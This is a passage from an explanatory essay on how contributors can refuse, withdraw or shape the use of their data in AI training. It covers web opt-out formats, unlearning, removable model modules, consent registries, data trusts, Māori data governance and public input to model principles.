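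The European Union gives such requests some legal weight. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, the source of the opt-out from text and data mining, lets owners of online work reserve their rights with a machine-readable notice. The EU's AI Act also obliges developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. But the directive doesn't fix a single format, and several are competing. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, compare ten, including these:

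| Method | Where the owner records a preference | What it covers | Separate choices about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | One file for the website | Site | None |
| Content Signals, from the web services company Cloudflare | Addition to robots.txt | Site | Training, AI output |
| AI Preferences, a draft from the internet standards body IETF | Addition to robots.txt | Site, page or single item | Training, AI output, search |
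| TDMRep | A file, a page's code, or data inside the work itself | Site, page or single item | Terms the owner writes |

The newer formats would let a newspaper allow search but refuse AI training. TDMRep can also attach a refusal to a photograph, and the notice stays with the picture unless someone removes it.

Crawlers can ignore all of these formats. In the research that Hutiri and colleagues review, crawlers complied less often as the instructions became stricter, many rarely checked robots.txt, and some pretended to be crawlers that faced fewer restrictions. One large dataset of images and captions contained hundreds of millions of items with copyright notices or requests not to copy them.

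### Old copies and other people's copies

A crawler that follows a site's instructions may already have copied its pages before the site refused. Common Crawl follows the instructions in place when it copies a page, and its archive goes back to 2008. Many large sites began blocking AI crawlers only in 2023, when the archive already held their pages.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) rechecked permissions for text that had already been collected. From FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text drawn from Common Crawl, they removed every page whose website blocked any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8 per cent. A developer could run the same check before training each new model, so that website operators could withdraw from later models without contacting anyone.

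However, the check works by web address, so it can miss copies posted at other addresses. Fan and colleagues searched the collection for documents that shared a passage of about 50 words with the *New York Times* website. These made up 0.354 per cent of the collection before the check and 0.267 per cent after it, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained. Much of it was articles that other sites had republished.

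A developer could search for the passages themselves and delete every copy. This would take more computing and would also remove some fair quotations, but the exclusion would apply to the work, as copyright does, rather than to the website. The nurse could then keep her posts out of the training data even if a care charity had pasted them into its own advice pages. She would have to give the developer the posts, or some fingerprint of them, so that it could find the copies.

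### Australia's plan

In October 2026, the Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* reported that the Australian government planned legislation to let AI companies train on authors' work without a licence. The Creators' Rights Alliance, a coalition of British creators' groups, says in *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026) that the government is considering the idea and that owners could opt out. All 23 alliance members signed the letter opposing the idea.

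British creators care because the copyright law that applies generally depends on where the copying happens. A company could copy a Kenyan poet's book in an Australian data centre and rely on the Australian rule, and the poet would have to opt out under Australian law.

The alliance's main objection is the amount of work involved. One image dataset, LAION-5B, contains almost 6 billion pictures, and an artist would have to find her own among them, along with every copy that a client or a fan has posted. Suppose that an illustrator has published 400 pictures, that each appears on ten websites, and that reporting one copy takes three minutes:

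- copies to report: 400 × 10 = 4,000
- time: 4,000 × 3 minutes = 200 hours

A contributor might have to start again with the next company. The British government made a similar proposal and dropped it after strong opposition from the creative industries. The alliance wants Australia to require companies to get permission first.

The case for an opt-out rule is that an opt-in rule would exclude all work whose authors can't be found, including most old forum posts, even if those authors would have agreed. A better system could also make opting out less work. With a public register, an illustrator could enter each picture once, and developers would be responsible for recognising copies. But, like an extended collective licence, the register would count people who had never heard of it as having agreed.

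### A discount for saying yes

Chatbot users and software developers can sometimes refuse when they buy access. In September 2026, Meta began selling its Muse Spark 1.3 model at two prices, one for customers who keep their data private and one for those who let Meta use it. The prices per million tokens come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, and the request limits come from *Day 0 support*, a page by LiteLLM, whose software connects developers to AI models.

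| | Standard | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Input, the text a customer sends | $1.25 | $0.10 |
| Cached input, text the system has recently processed | $0.15 | $0.002 |
| Output, the text the model writes | $4.25 | $0.20 |
| Requests allowed per minute | 3,000 | 100 |

The model is the same at both prices. According to *Models*, Meta's documentation for the previous version, contributors get the discount in exchange for letting Meta train future models on their prompts and the replies.

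The gap between the two prices gives a rough price for permission. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated it in *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs* (2026) for an AI agent that reads 30 tokens for every one it writes. His calculation ignores caching, although agents often reread the same files. If nine-tenths of the input were cached, the price would be much lower:

- no caching: $1.35 − $0.10 ≈ $1.24 per million tokens
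- nine-tenths of input cached: $0.39 − $0.02 ≈ $0.37 per million tokens

Neither figure measures what the data is worth to Meta. The company may also be cutting its price to win customers from rivals, and the lower cap on requests makes the cheaper version less useful to a large business.

Whether a customer consents freely depends on what she would lose by refusing. By Tunguz's figures, a developer who uses 10 million tokens a day would pay about $4,900 a year to keep her data private and $377 if she shared it. The discount is not a threat, since she is no worse off than if Meta had offered only the standard price. She can also use another provider. But a student who needs the model for her degree and can afford only the cheaper version has little choice. If every good model were priced this way, mainly richer customers would be able to afford privacy.

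The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks large companies deliberately choose expensive business plans to protect their data, according to InternetUA's *Дані користувачів замість повної оплати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The same report says Meta collected data by monitoring how its own employees worked at their computers, but paused the programme in June after criticism. An employee who dislikes being monitored may have to risk her job to refuse, which is much more serious than losing a discount.

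A person who accepts the discount may be handing over other people's words. An agent can read neighbouring folders and the output of other programs, so the software company Vercel warns its customers that Meta may receive more than the developer meant to send. It advises them to keep personal data and clients' code off the contributor tier. Suppose a care home ignored this advice and used that tier for an app that answers relatives' questions about dementia. The home would get the discount and Meta would get the relatives' messages, but the relatives would not have agreed to this unless the home had asked them.

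### Taking something out of a trained model

Deleting a text from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. If the developer of the one-number model deletes the file that contains the 9, the model is still 5, and only retraining would bring it to 3.

Unlearning methods try to remove a text's effect without the expense of retraining. One kind estimates that effect with an influence function and subtracts it. In this example, the estimated effect of the 9 is 1.33, so the model moves from 5 to 3.67. Retraining without the 9 would give 3, so about a third of its effect remains.

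Another kind trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text, as the Dartmouth researchers did with the free books in their payment experiment. In the example, this pushes the model away from the 9, but it is hard to know when to stop. The right place to stop is 3. By 1, the model has become worse at predicting the 2 and the 4, which nobody asked it to forget. An unnatural gap in a model's knowledge can also reveal that the developer removed something.

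To test these methods, researchers can invent some people, train a model on facts about them, and then make it unlearn a few of those facts. They then compare it with a model that never saw the unlearned facts. If the two models give similar answers, the method has worked for the questions asked. The test can't rule out that a different question or a little more training would bring the facts back. A model may also have learned from a passage that it doesn't repeat.

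The test is still useful for a text with a large effect, such as the only guide to repairing a rare tractor, because the engineer could ask the chatbot about the repair before and after unlearning. But the nurse's posts probably change the model by less than the random variation between two training runs, so the company could pass the test without unlearning them. To check that it had kept its promise, she would need an auditor to inspect its records.

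Unlearning also affects only the model the developer changes, not earlier copies or other models trained on its output. And under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful.

### A model with removable parts

A developer can avoid some of these problems by keeping different owners' data apart from the start. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, built a model in which each data owner's contribution sits in its own removable module. Their method has four steps:

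1. The developer trains a shared model on public text. Theirs had 7 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens.
2. Each owner takes a copy of part of that model and trains it on her own data, leaving the rest unchanged. She never has to send the data to anyone.
3. The developer combines the finished modules. For each token, a *router* picks the modules that seem most relevant, up to four at a time.
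4. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes her module and its entry in the router. Nobody has to retrain the rest.

In the experiment, seven collections, including news, Reddit posts, computer code and academic papers, stood in for private data. The combined model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the model trained only on public text. When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

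Keeping the data apart can modestly lower performance. In a smaller test with four collections, the modular model scored 47.8. An ordinary model of the same type, trained on all the data together, scored 46.3 with the same computing power and 51.5 with about twice as much.

Deleting the module is a much stronger form of withdrawal than unlearning, because it removes everything the module learned from the owner's data. But it doesn't remove what the rest of the model learned from copies of that data. The researchers made sure that their public text did not overlap with the seven collections. On the real web, a newspaper could remove its module, but the model would still have been trained on any of its articles that other sites had republished in the public text. Anyone who had already downloaded the complete model could also keep using the module.

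Modules can leak their training data while they are part of the model. Shi and colleagues prompted the model with the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, ten times each. It reproduced 0.7 per cent of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model not trained on the collection. The researchers recommend extra privacy protection for sensitive data.

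The main obstacle for scattered individual contributors is that each has too little data. Each owner trained a module on 50 billion tokens, reusing smaller collections several times, while the novelist's life's work is one million tokens. She would have to join a group, such as a guild of novelists, which could own a module and remove it if its members voted to. If she alone withdrew, the guild would have to retrain the module without her work. That would still take far less computing than retraining the whole model, which needed 1.4 trillion tokens in all.

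### Asking when somebody uses the model

Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony's AI research company, propose asking contributors for permission each time a customer makes a request. They argue that permission to train is too broad, because it covers everything a model may later produce. A singer might be happy for fans to use a copy of her voice in their own songs, but not for it to be used in an advertisement or someone else's hit.

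In their proposal, creators enter conditions in a *consent registry*, and anyone who isn't in it counts as having refused. One AI agent reads the customer's request and picks out the works and people it names. A second agent looks them up and allows the request only if it meets the creators' conditions. Creators can change their conditions, set an end date, or withdraw, and can see which requests have mentioned them.

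In the worked example, a customer asks the system to sing "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. Her registry entry, based on terms she offered in a real pilot scheme, allows customers to use her voice with their own original songs. The system refuses because the request falls outside those terms, and the song also isn't in the registry. It then suggests that the customer upload a song of their own.

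Nobody has tested the design, and Hutiri and colleagues list several problems with it. People will try to trick the agents, a song's many owners may disagree, famous artists will probably earn most of the money, and somebody has to run the registry. Sony also owns a large record company, which could benefit from a system that charges for each use. A customer could avoid the check by describing Grimes's voice without naming her.

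The bigger limitation is that the system can check only what a customer asks for by name. Someone asking how to calm a confused parent is unlikely to type the nurse's name, so the registry would have nothing to look up, even though her data may have contributed to the answer. A singer who withdraws her permission stops new songs in her voice but doesn't remove anything the model learned in training.

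### What refusals do to the models

Developers have less reason to resist refusals if their models perform about as well without the missing text. Fan and colleagues trained two models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. One used the full FineWeb-Edu collection and the other used a version without the 8 per cent that websites had blocked. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first averaged 42.5 and the second 42.8, a difference that is probably due to chance. When they also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, about another 4 per cent of the text, the average was 42.6.

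The refusals did have some effect. The second model was worse at questions based on tables and lists, and at spotting false claims written to mislead. The researchers also took a model that had learned from 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it a little further, with and without the blocked medical sites. Including those sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a mixed test of health and science from 44.5 to 46.9.

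So honouring today's web opt-outs seems to make a small general model almost no worse, but a model meant for doctors may need licensed material. It is unclear whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger, or if many more sites refuse. The result is less reassuring for owners than for developers. The second model probably did so well partly because republished copies filled the gaps, in which case the publishers' refusals had not kept their work out of the training data.

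Other researchers have gone further and used only public-domain and openly licensed text. In 2025 one team trained models with 7 billion parameters on a collection of such text, the Common Pile, and they did about as well as Meta's models of that size from 2023. This shows that useful models don't need unlicensed text, though leading models have advanced a long way since 2023. An open licence is weaker evidence of consent than it looks because, like an old mandate to a collecting society, it may predate generative AI.

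The damage also depends on who refuses. Government agencies and universities will probably keep publishing no matter what AI companies do. A specialist site funded by advertising has more reason to refuse if chatbots answer its readers' questions, and other sites may not cover the same subject. A few good sites about rare diseases could therefore do more damage by refusing than a hundred general news sites.

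### How each way of refusing meets the four conditions

| Way of refusing | Informed | Free | Specific | Withdrawable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web opt-outs, including Australia's plan | No, because silence counts as agreement | Partly, since blocking crawlers can cost a site readers | Only in the newer formats | For future models, if developers check again |
| Paying Meta's standard price | The customer, yes; other people whose words she sends, often not | Depends on whether she can afford it | No, since the discount covers training any future Meta model | For new prompts |
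| Unlearning | Does not affect this | Does not affect this | Does not affect this | Partly, and hard to verify |
| A removable module | Yes, if the developer explains the uses | Yes, since the owner can simply keep her data | Yes, if the developer switches the module off for uses she rejects | Yes, except for copies elsewhere |
| Permission at the point of use | Yes, and she can see the requests | Yes, because the default is no | Yes, down to a single kind of output | For new outputs, not for training |

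Modules and registries best allow contributors to refuse or withdraw, but both were designed for owners with a large collection or a recognisable name. If the nurse's forum trained a module on its members' posts, the forum would have the power to remove it. The nurse could ask the forum to leave her posts out of the next version, but the forum would decide whether and when to train one.

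## Which arrangements give contributors a say in how a model behaves?

A forum that owned a removable module could take its members' posts out of a model, but it couldn't stop the rest of the model from helping an insurer reject claims. The nurse may care more about those claims than about her posts. To influence how the model handles them, she and other contributors would need a contract with the developer, control of data it needs, control of the model itself, or a part in writing the rules that the developer trains the model to follow. How useful each would be to her depends on who speaks for her, whether she can refuse after losing a vote, what obliges the developer to comply, and whether anyone could tell if it didn't.

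### Bargaining over more than the price

A single forum user has little bargaining power because a developer can do without her posts. RadicalxChange's *The Data Freedom Act* outlines a law, first proposed in 2020, under which people would join data coalitions that negotiate with technology companies over the price and terms of using their data. A coalition of nurses, for example, might license its members' posts for an assistant that helps families but forbid their use in deciding insurance claims. A member who opposed the deal would need the right to leave and withdraw her posts, and even then she could only keep them out of later models, not those already trained on them.

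Coalitions would probably need an exemption from US competition law. In the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Trump administration asked Congress to consider one. RadicalxChange calls this the rule that the 2021 Anthropic memo said was missing, but the recommendation is narrower. It would let "rights holders" bargain together over "compensation". It doesn't cover what a model may do with their work, or the binding arbitration that RadicalxChange wants when talks fail. The administration also asked Congress not to decide when a company needs a licence.

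Under a law with that wording, authors could safely agree on a price, but they might still risk a lawsuit if they jointly refused to sell to any company that rejected limits on use. Even a narrow exemption may be hard to pass. A bill to let news publishers bargain jointly with dominant platforms has repeatedly cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee but never reached a floor vote.

The trade union SAG-AFTRA has come closest to winning a change in what a model produces. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 to invited users in autumn 2025, its policy was to copy a performer's voice and likeness only if the performer opted in. Users still generated footage of the actor Bryan Cranston, who told the union. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that the company then agreed to work with the union and leading talent agencies to prevent unauthorised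 copies. According to a joint statement by SAG-AFTRA (2025) and the other parties on 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its safeguards for people who had not opted in.

The performers won this within weeks, without selling any data. But OpenAI only agreed to enforce a rule it already had, after a famous actor complained. A public statement is also harder to enforce in court than a contract. Checking compliance is difficult. Anyone with access to Sora could ask it for a video of Cranston, but MPR News (2025) reported that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, said rightsholders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material. Checking would be even harder for the nurses, because an insurer decides claims in private.

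Participants at a King's College London workshop in October 2025 repeatedly named collective bargaining as a promising way to correct the imbalance of power that opt-outs leave in place. Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix (2026), in *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI*, add that government should make sure creators with no institution behind them also get a collective voice. The Sora case suggests why they would need the help, since the nurses' forum has no union for this purpose and no member as famous as Bryan Cranston.

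### A public trust that holds the data

In a trust, trustees manage an asset for other people and normally have a legal duty to act in those people's interests. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a national trust for training data. A shorter article of the same name, which Chan and Bradley wrote that year for the University of Cambridge's Bennett Institute, compares the proposed trust to UK Biobank, which manages health data from more than 500,000 people.

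The data trust proposed by Chan and colleagues would collect text from the web, add data from technology companies and annotators, and license all of it to commercial developers, asking for a share of their revenue in return. It could also set conditions on the finished model, such as regular audits of its answers or a cap on requests to stop people from flooding the web with poor material. Chan and colleagues wanted these conditions to protect the quality of online information, but a trust with the same powers could forbid an insurer from using the model to reject claims.

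Only some contributors could refuse. Annotators could choose whether to add their work, and so could users of sites that prohibit scraping, but the trust would collect most other public text without asking, within the limits of copyright and privacy law. Chan and colleagues also consider having the government order companies to hand over their users' data. They argue that private, unaccountable control is far worse, and that many users never meaningfully agreed to the platforms' terms. That criticism is fair, but the users wouldn't have agreed to the trust either.

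To stop developers from quietly training on other data, the trust would make three checks:

1. It hides secret pairs of phrases in the data. For example, "the lamplighter of Brill" might always lead to "seven copper spoons". A model that has trained on the data should complete the phrase, and any other model almost certainly won't.
2. The developer saves copies of the half-trained model and records which data it used between one copy and the next. The trust picks a few of these intervals, repeats the training, and checks that it arrives at nearly the same model.
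3. The company that rents out the computers compares a digital fingerprint of the model the trust has checked with the one the developer puts into service.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge gaps in all three checks. A developer could pass the first by training on the trust's data as well as its own. The second should catch this, but it is expensive, and no method of choosing the intervals is formally guaranteed to work. The third fails if the developer runs the model on its own machines and lets nobody else see the final version. All three checks concern the data, so the trust would still need audits to find out whether the model behaved as agreed.

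The trust's influence would also depend on developers needing its data. Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 that AI-generated training text could weaken the trust's position, and wanted governments to act early. Developers now train partly on such text, and they already hold their own copies of much of the web.

Companies might lobby or corrupt the trustees, and a government might press them to approve data for an intelligence agency's model or to remove inconvenient facts. Chan and colleagues suggest independence like a central bank's, funded by royalties. But the more independent the trustees are, the less influence the nurse has over them. The proposal leaves open how to choose the trustees, the detail that would matter most to her.

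*The Public Trust in Data* proposes a version in which American states and cities hold residents' location and personal data and allow its use only if it benefits the public broadly. That could limit the insurer, but the state or city would judge the benefit on residents' behalf. The proposal might also conflict with the White House framework, which says states should not regulate AI development.

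### Communities that keep the model

A community can avoid some of these problems by training its own model, or by keeping control of one that others train. In *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) examine how artists' groups govern where their work is stored, the terms on which it circulates, and what happens when a model learns from it. They find that artists have established control over storage and circulation, but not over the trained model.

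The TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative formed after a gallery closed in 2023, gives artists extensive control over their archive. Each artist's studio keeps its own files, members vote every quarter on who looks after the collection, and they can withdraw their work. But they can't withdraw it in the same way from a model trained on the archive.

The Serpentine gallery's Choral Data Trust built a collection specifically for training AI, with 15 British choirs and a data steward. The choirs consented to the training, but they have no say in who may adapt the model or what happens to it when the exhibition closes.

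Keeping personal data on people's own devices doesn't give them a say in how a model behaves. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns from what people type without their messages leaving the phone, because each phone sends back only changes to the model. Google still holds the resulting model. Attaching a request to the data may not give contributors a say either. Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used family of open licences, has proposed signals with which an author can ask that any model trained on her work be released openly. Perry and colleagues point out that these signals bind only developers who choose to honour them.

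They want communities to set the terms for adapting a trained model and for withdrawing from it. They want contributors to see those terms in plain words when they contribute, and systems to treat refusal as a normal answer. They also want communities to decide openly who does the upkeep and whether it is paid, because otherwise the work falls to whoever can afford to do it for nothing. Nobody has yet shown that a group of artists can run a model this way, and Perry and colleagues list the cost of computing and the difficulty of withdrawal among the open problems.

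Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, already controls its own models. Tribes in the far north set it up more than 30 years ago to revive the Māori language, te reo, which the government had suppressed for decades. It has since built language tools, including Rongo, an app that teaches pronunciation. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service through which other software can use these tools. *Kaitiakitanga* roughly means guardianship, and the licence applies it to both the recordings and "the models derived from the data".

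Anyone who wants to use Te Hiku's service must sign a legally binding agreement that forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and anything else that conflicts with Māori control of that data (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). Because Te Hiku runs the service itself, it can refuse customers whose plans it dislikes, though it may struggle to find out what a customer does with a transcript afterwards.

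People who use Rongo have less control than Te Hiku does. Te Hiku Media's licence for the app makes the broadcaster guardian of whatever they share. It may use the data to improve its models, but only for purposes it judges to fit Māori customs and the revival of the language. A user who disagrees can stop sharing, and she may have more ways to object than a Meta customer would, because tribes founded Te Hiku.

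The licence can't bind companies that never sign it, such as a developer that copies te reo from the web. Kukutai notes that New Zealand's privacy law doesn't recognise collective rights. The labels Indigenous communities put on recordings and research data have no legal force. In RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), tribal leaders were still urging government agencies to adopt a new framework for using Māori data in AI.

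### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers can also consult the public about the written principles they use in post-training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, let members of the public write a set. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used an online platform called Polis to cast 38,252 votes on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and they contributed 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers had 275 statements left after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and off-topic entries.

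To choose among these, they used a rule that protects minorities. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose that the groups had 800 and 200 people:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
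| Divisive | 100% | 30% | 86% | 1.00 × 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Shared | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74 |

The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own principles. The resulting cut-off of 0.723 would include the shared statement and exclude the divisive one, although they are equally popular overall.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, since the chosen principles govern the model even when people who rejected them use it. The scoring partly answers this objection, because a fairly large minority can block a rule. But that minority can't add a rule the others dislike, and a religious minority of 3 per cent, spread across both groups, would hardly change the level of support in either.

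Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles. About half the ideas in the two sets of principles overlapped, but the public's set put more weight on impartiality and on adapting to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and scored about the same as the other model on general knowledge (72.3 against 72.4 per cent) and school maths (85.6 against 85.2 per cent). When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

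On survey questions about politics, the model trained with the public's rules matched the views of every US political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to take sides, as people had asked. Writing rules therefore gives people a different kind of influence from having a model learn their opinions from what they post.

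The experiment is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model followed the public's rules, because the researchers had no direct measure of that. They also left the model to settle conflicts between the rules. Outsiders would have the same difficulty checking whether a company had kept a promise to adopt the public's rules, and this company had promised nothing beyond the experiment.

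Anthropic's staff still write Claude's principles. The company announced an 84-page constitution for the model in January 2026 (Sibarium, 2026, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*), which Carlsmith helped write as an employee (Carlsmith, 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). Anthropic (2026) has also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, but it didn't have them draft rules.

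OpenAI has compared public opinion with its rulebook, the Model Spec. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several contentious prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the rulebook, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed with it most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others, and set others aside on principle or for practical reasons.

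In its consultation on how its models should behave, OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted participants' rankings and decided what to change. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it says that changes to the most authoritative rules are less likely to succeed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this kind of consultation as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, but participants could only give their opinions, as in a focus group.

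In the United States, a law requiring companies to follow rules set by the public would run into constitutional free speech protections, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*. A government that builds its own model avoids this problem because it can bind itself to those rules. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that these national projects draft, test, criticise and revise their principles with the public in repeated rounds. It describes commercial models, designed for use everywhere, as "fully accountable nowhere". Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly that represents the whole world and is independent of AI companies and governments. Such an assembly would be harder for either to control, but companies could ignore its decisions unless governments enforced them.

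### Consent or a collective decision

People who want better ways to refuse, such as consent registries and artists' cooperatives, mostly think developers should get permission from each contributor. In their view, developers skipped this step, and better tools and stronger bargaining would let them do it properly.

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that individual permission is the wrong place to start, because technology companies mainly want data for what it reveals about populations, not about the person who supplied it. Suppose the nurse freely lets the insurer use her posts, and its model learns from them which early symptoms usually lead to expensive home care. The insurer then turns down a man with those symptoms. The nurse couldn't consent for him, and he had no data to withhold because he had never posted anything.

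The LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* calls such links between people *horizontal* relations, and concludes that individual rights of privacy or contract can't capture everything at stake in them. Viljoen's *Socializing Data Value* (2021) finds the same flaw in proposals to give people control of their data and to pay them for it. A higher fee for the nurse would do nothing for the man. The alternative is for the public to decide, ideally democratically, which uses of data about a population it will accept.

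Viljoen gives a convincing reason why consent isn't enough, but a less convincing reason to do without it. Honouring the nurse's refusal may not protect the man, but it respects her wish not to help the insurer. A town may vote to add fluoride to its water although some residents object, because they all drink from the same supply, but it may not vote to enrol a resident in a drug trial without their consent. Rules about what insurers may do with AI are like the fluoride decision, since they apply to everyone at once. Using the nurse's account of her own illness is more like the drug trial, so a vote by her neighbours can't override her refusal.

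In Fan and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the 8 per cent of text that websites had blocked made little difference to general performance. This weakens one possible argument for collective decisions, that individual vetoes might deprive everyone of something valuable, such as a model that spots a dangerous combination of drugs. The argument would be strong if a few refusals could spoil the model. A legislature could often forbid harmful uses for everyone and still let individuals keep their own words out of permitted uses.

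### Who gets a vote

The people who contribute to a model are often not the people it affects. Suppose 5,000 people have posted on the dementia forum and the insurer has 2 million customers. If only the contributors voted on how the insurer may use the model, they would decide for 400 times as many people. If the customers voted too, the contributors would have about 0.25 per cent of the votes, and the customers could approve a use of the posts that every nurse opposed.

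The insurer's customers have the better claim to decide how it treats them, while the contributors have the better claim to decide whether their posts go into the model. Public consultations so far have not specifically asked either group. Huang and colleagues, for example, sampled American adults, although people all over the world had written the model's training text.

The size of the electorate can also decide the result. Māori make up about 17 per cent of New Zealand's population, so a national trust run by majority vote could license Māori-language recordings for purposes that most Māori rejected. Te Hiku avoids this by keeping the decision within the community.

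Smaller groups still have to decide how much one member can refuse or permit. Kukutai says genealogy, which for Māori includes ancestry and DNA, is widely considered sacred. A woman who uploads her family tree also reveals facts about her cousins, but she can't consent on their behalf. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, an interviewee calls individual ownership of data a very *Pākehā* (New Zealand European) idea, because families and tribes hold their knowledge collectively.

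Te Hiku needs agreement from both the community's guardians and the individual contributors. The guardians decide what its models are for. According to The Spinoff, it trains them only on material that people have fully agreed to contribute, and those people keep ownership. Getting both kinds of agreement is easier for an archive with about 1,000 hours of recordings than for a copy of the web.
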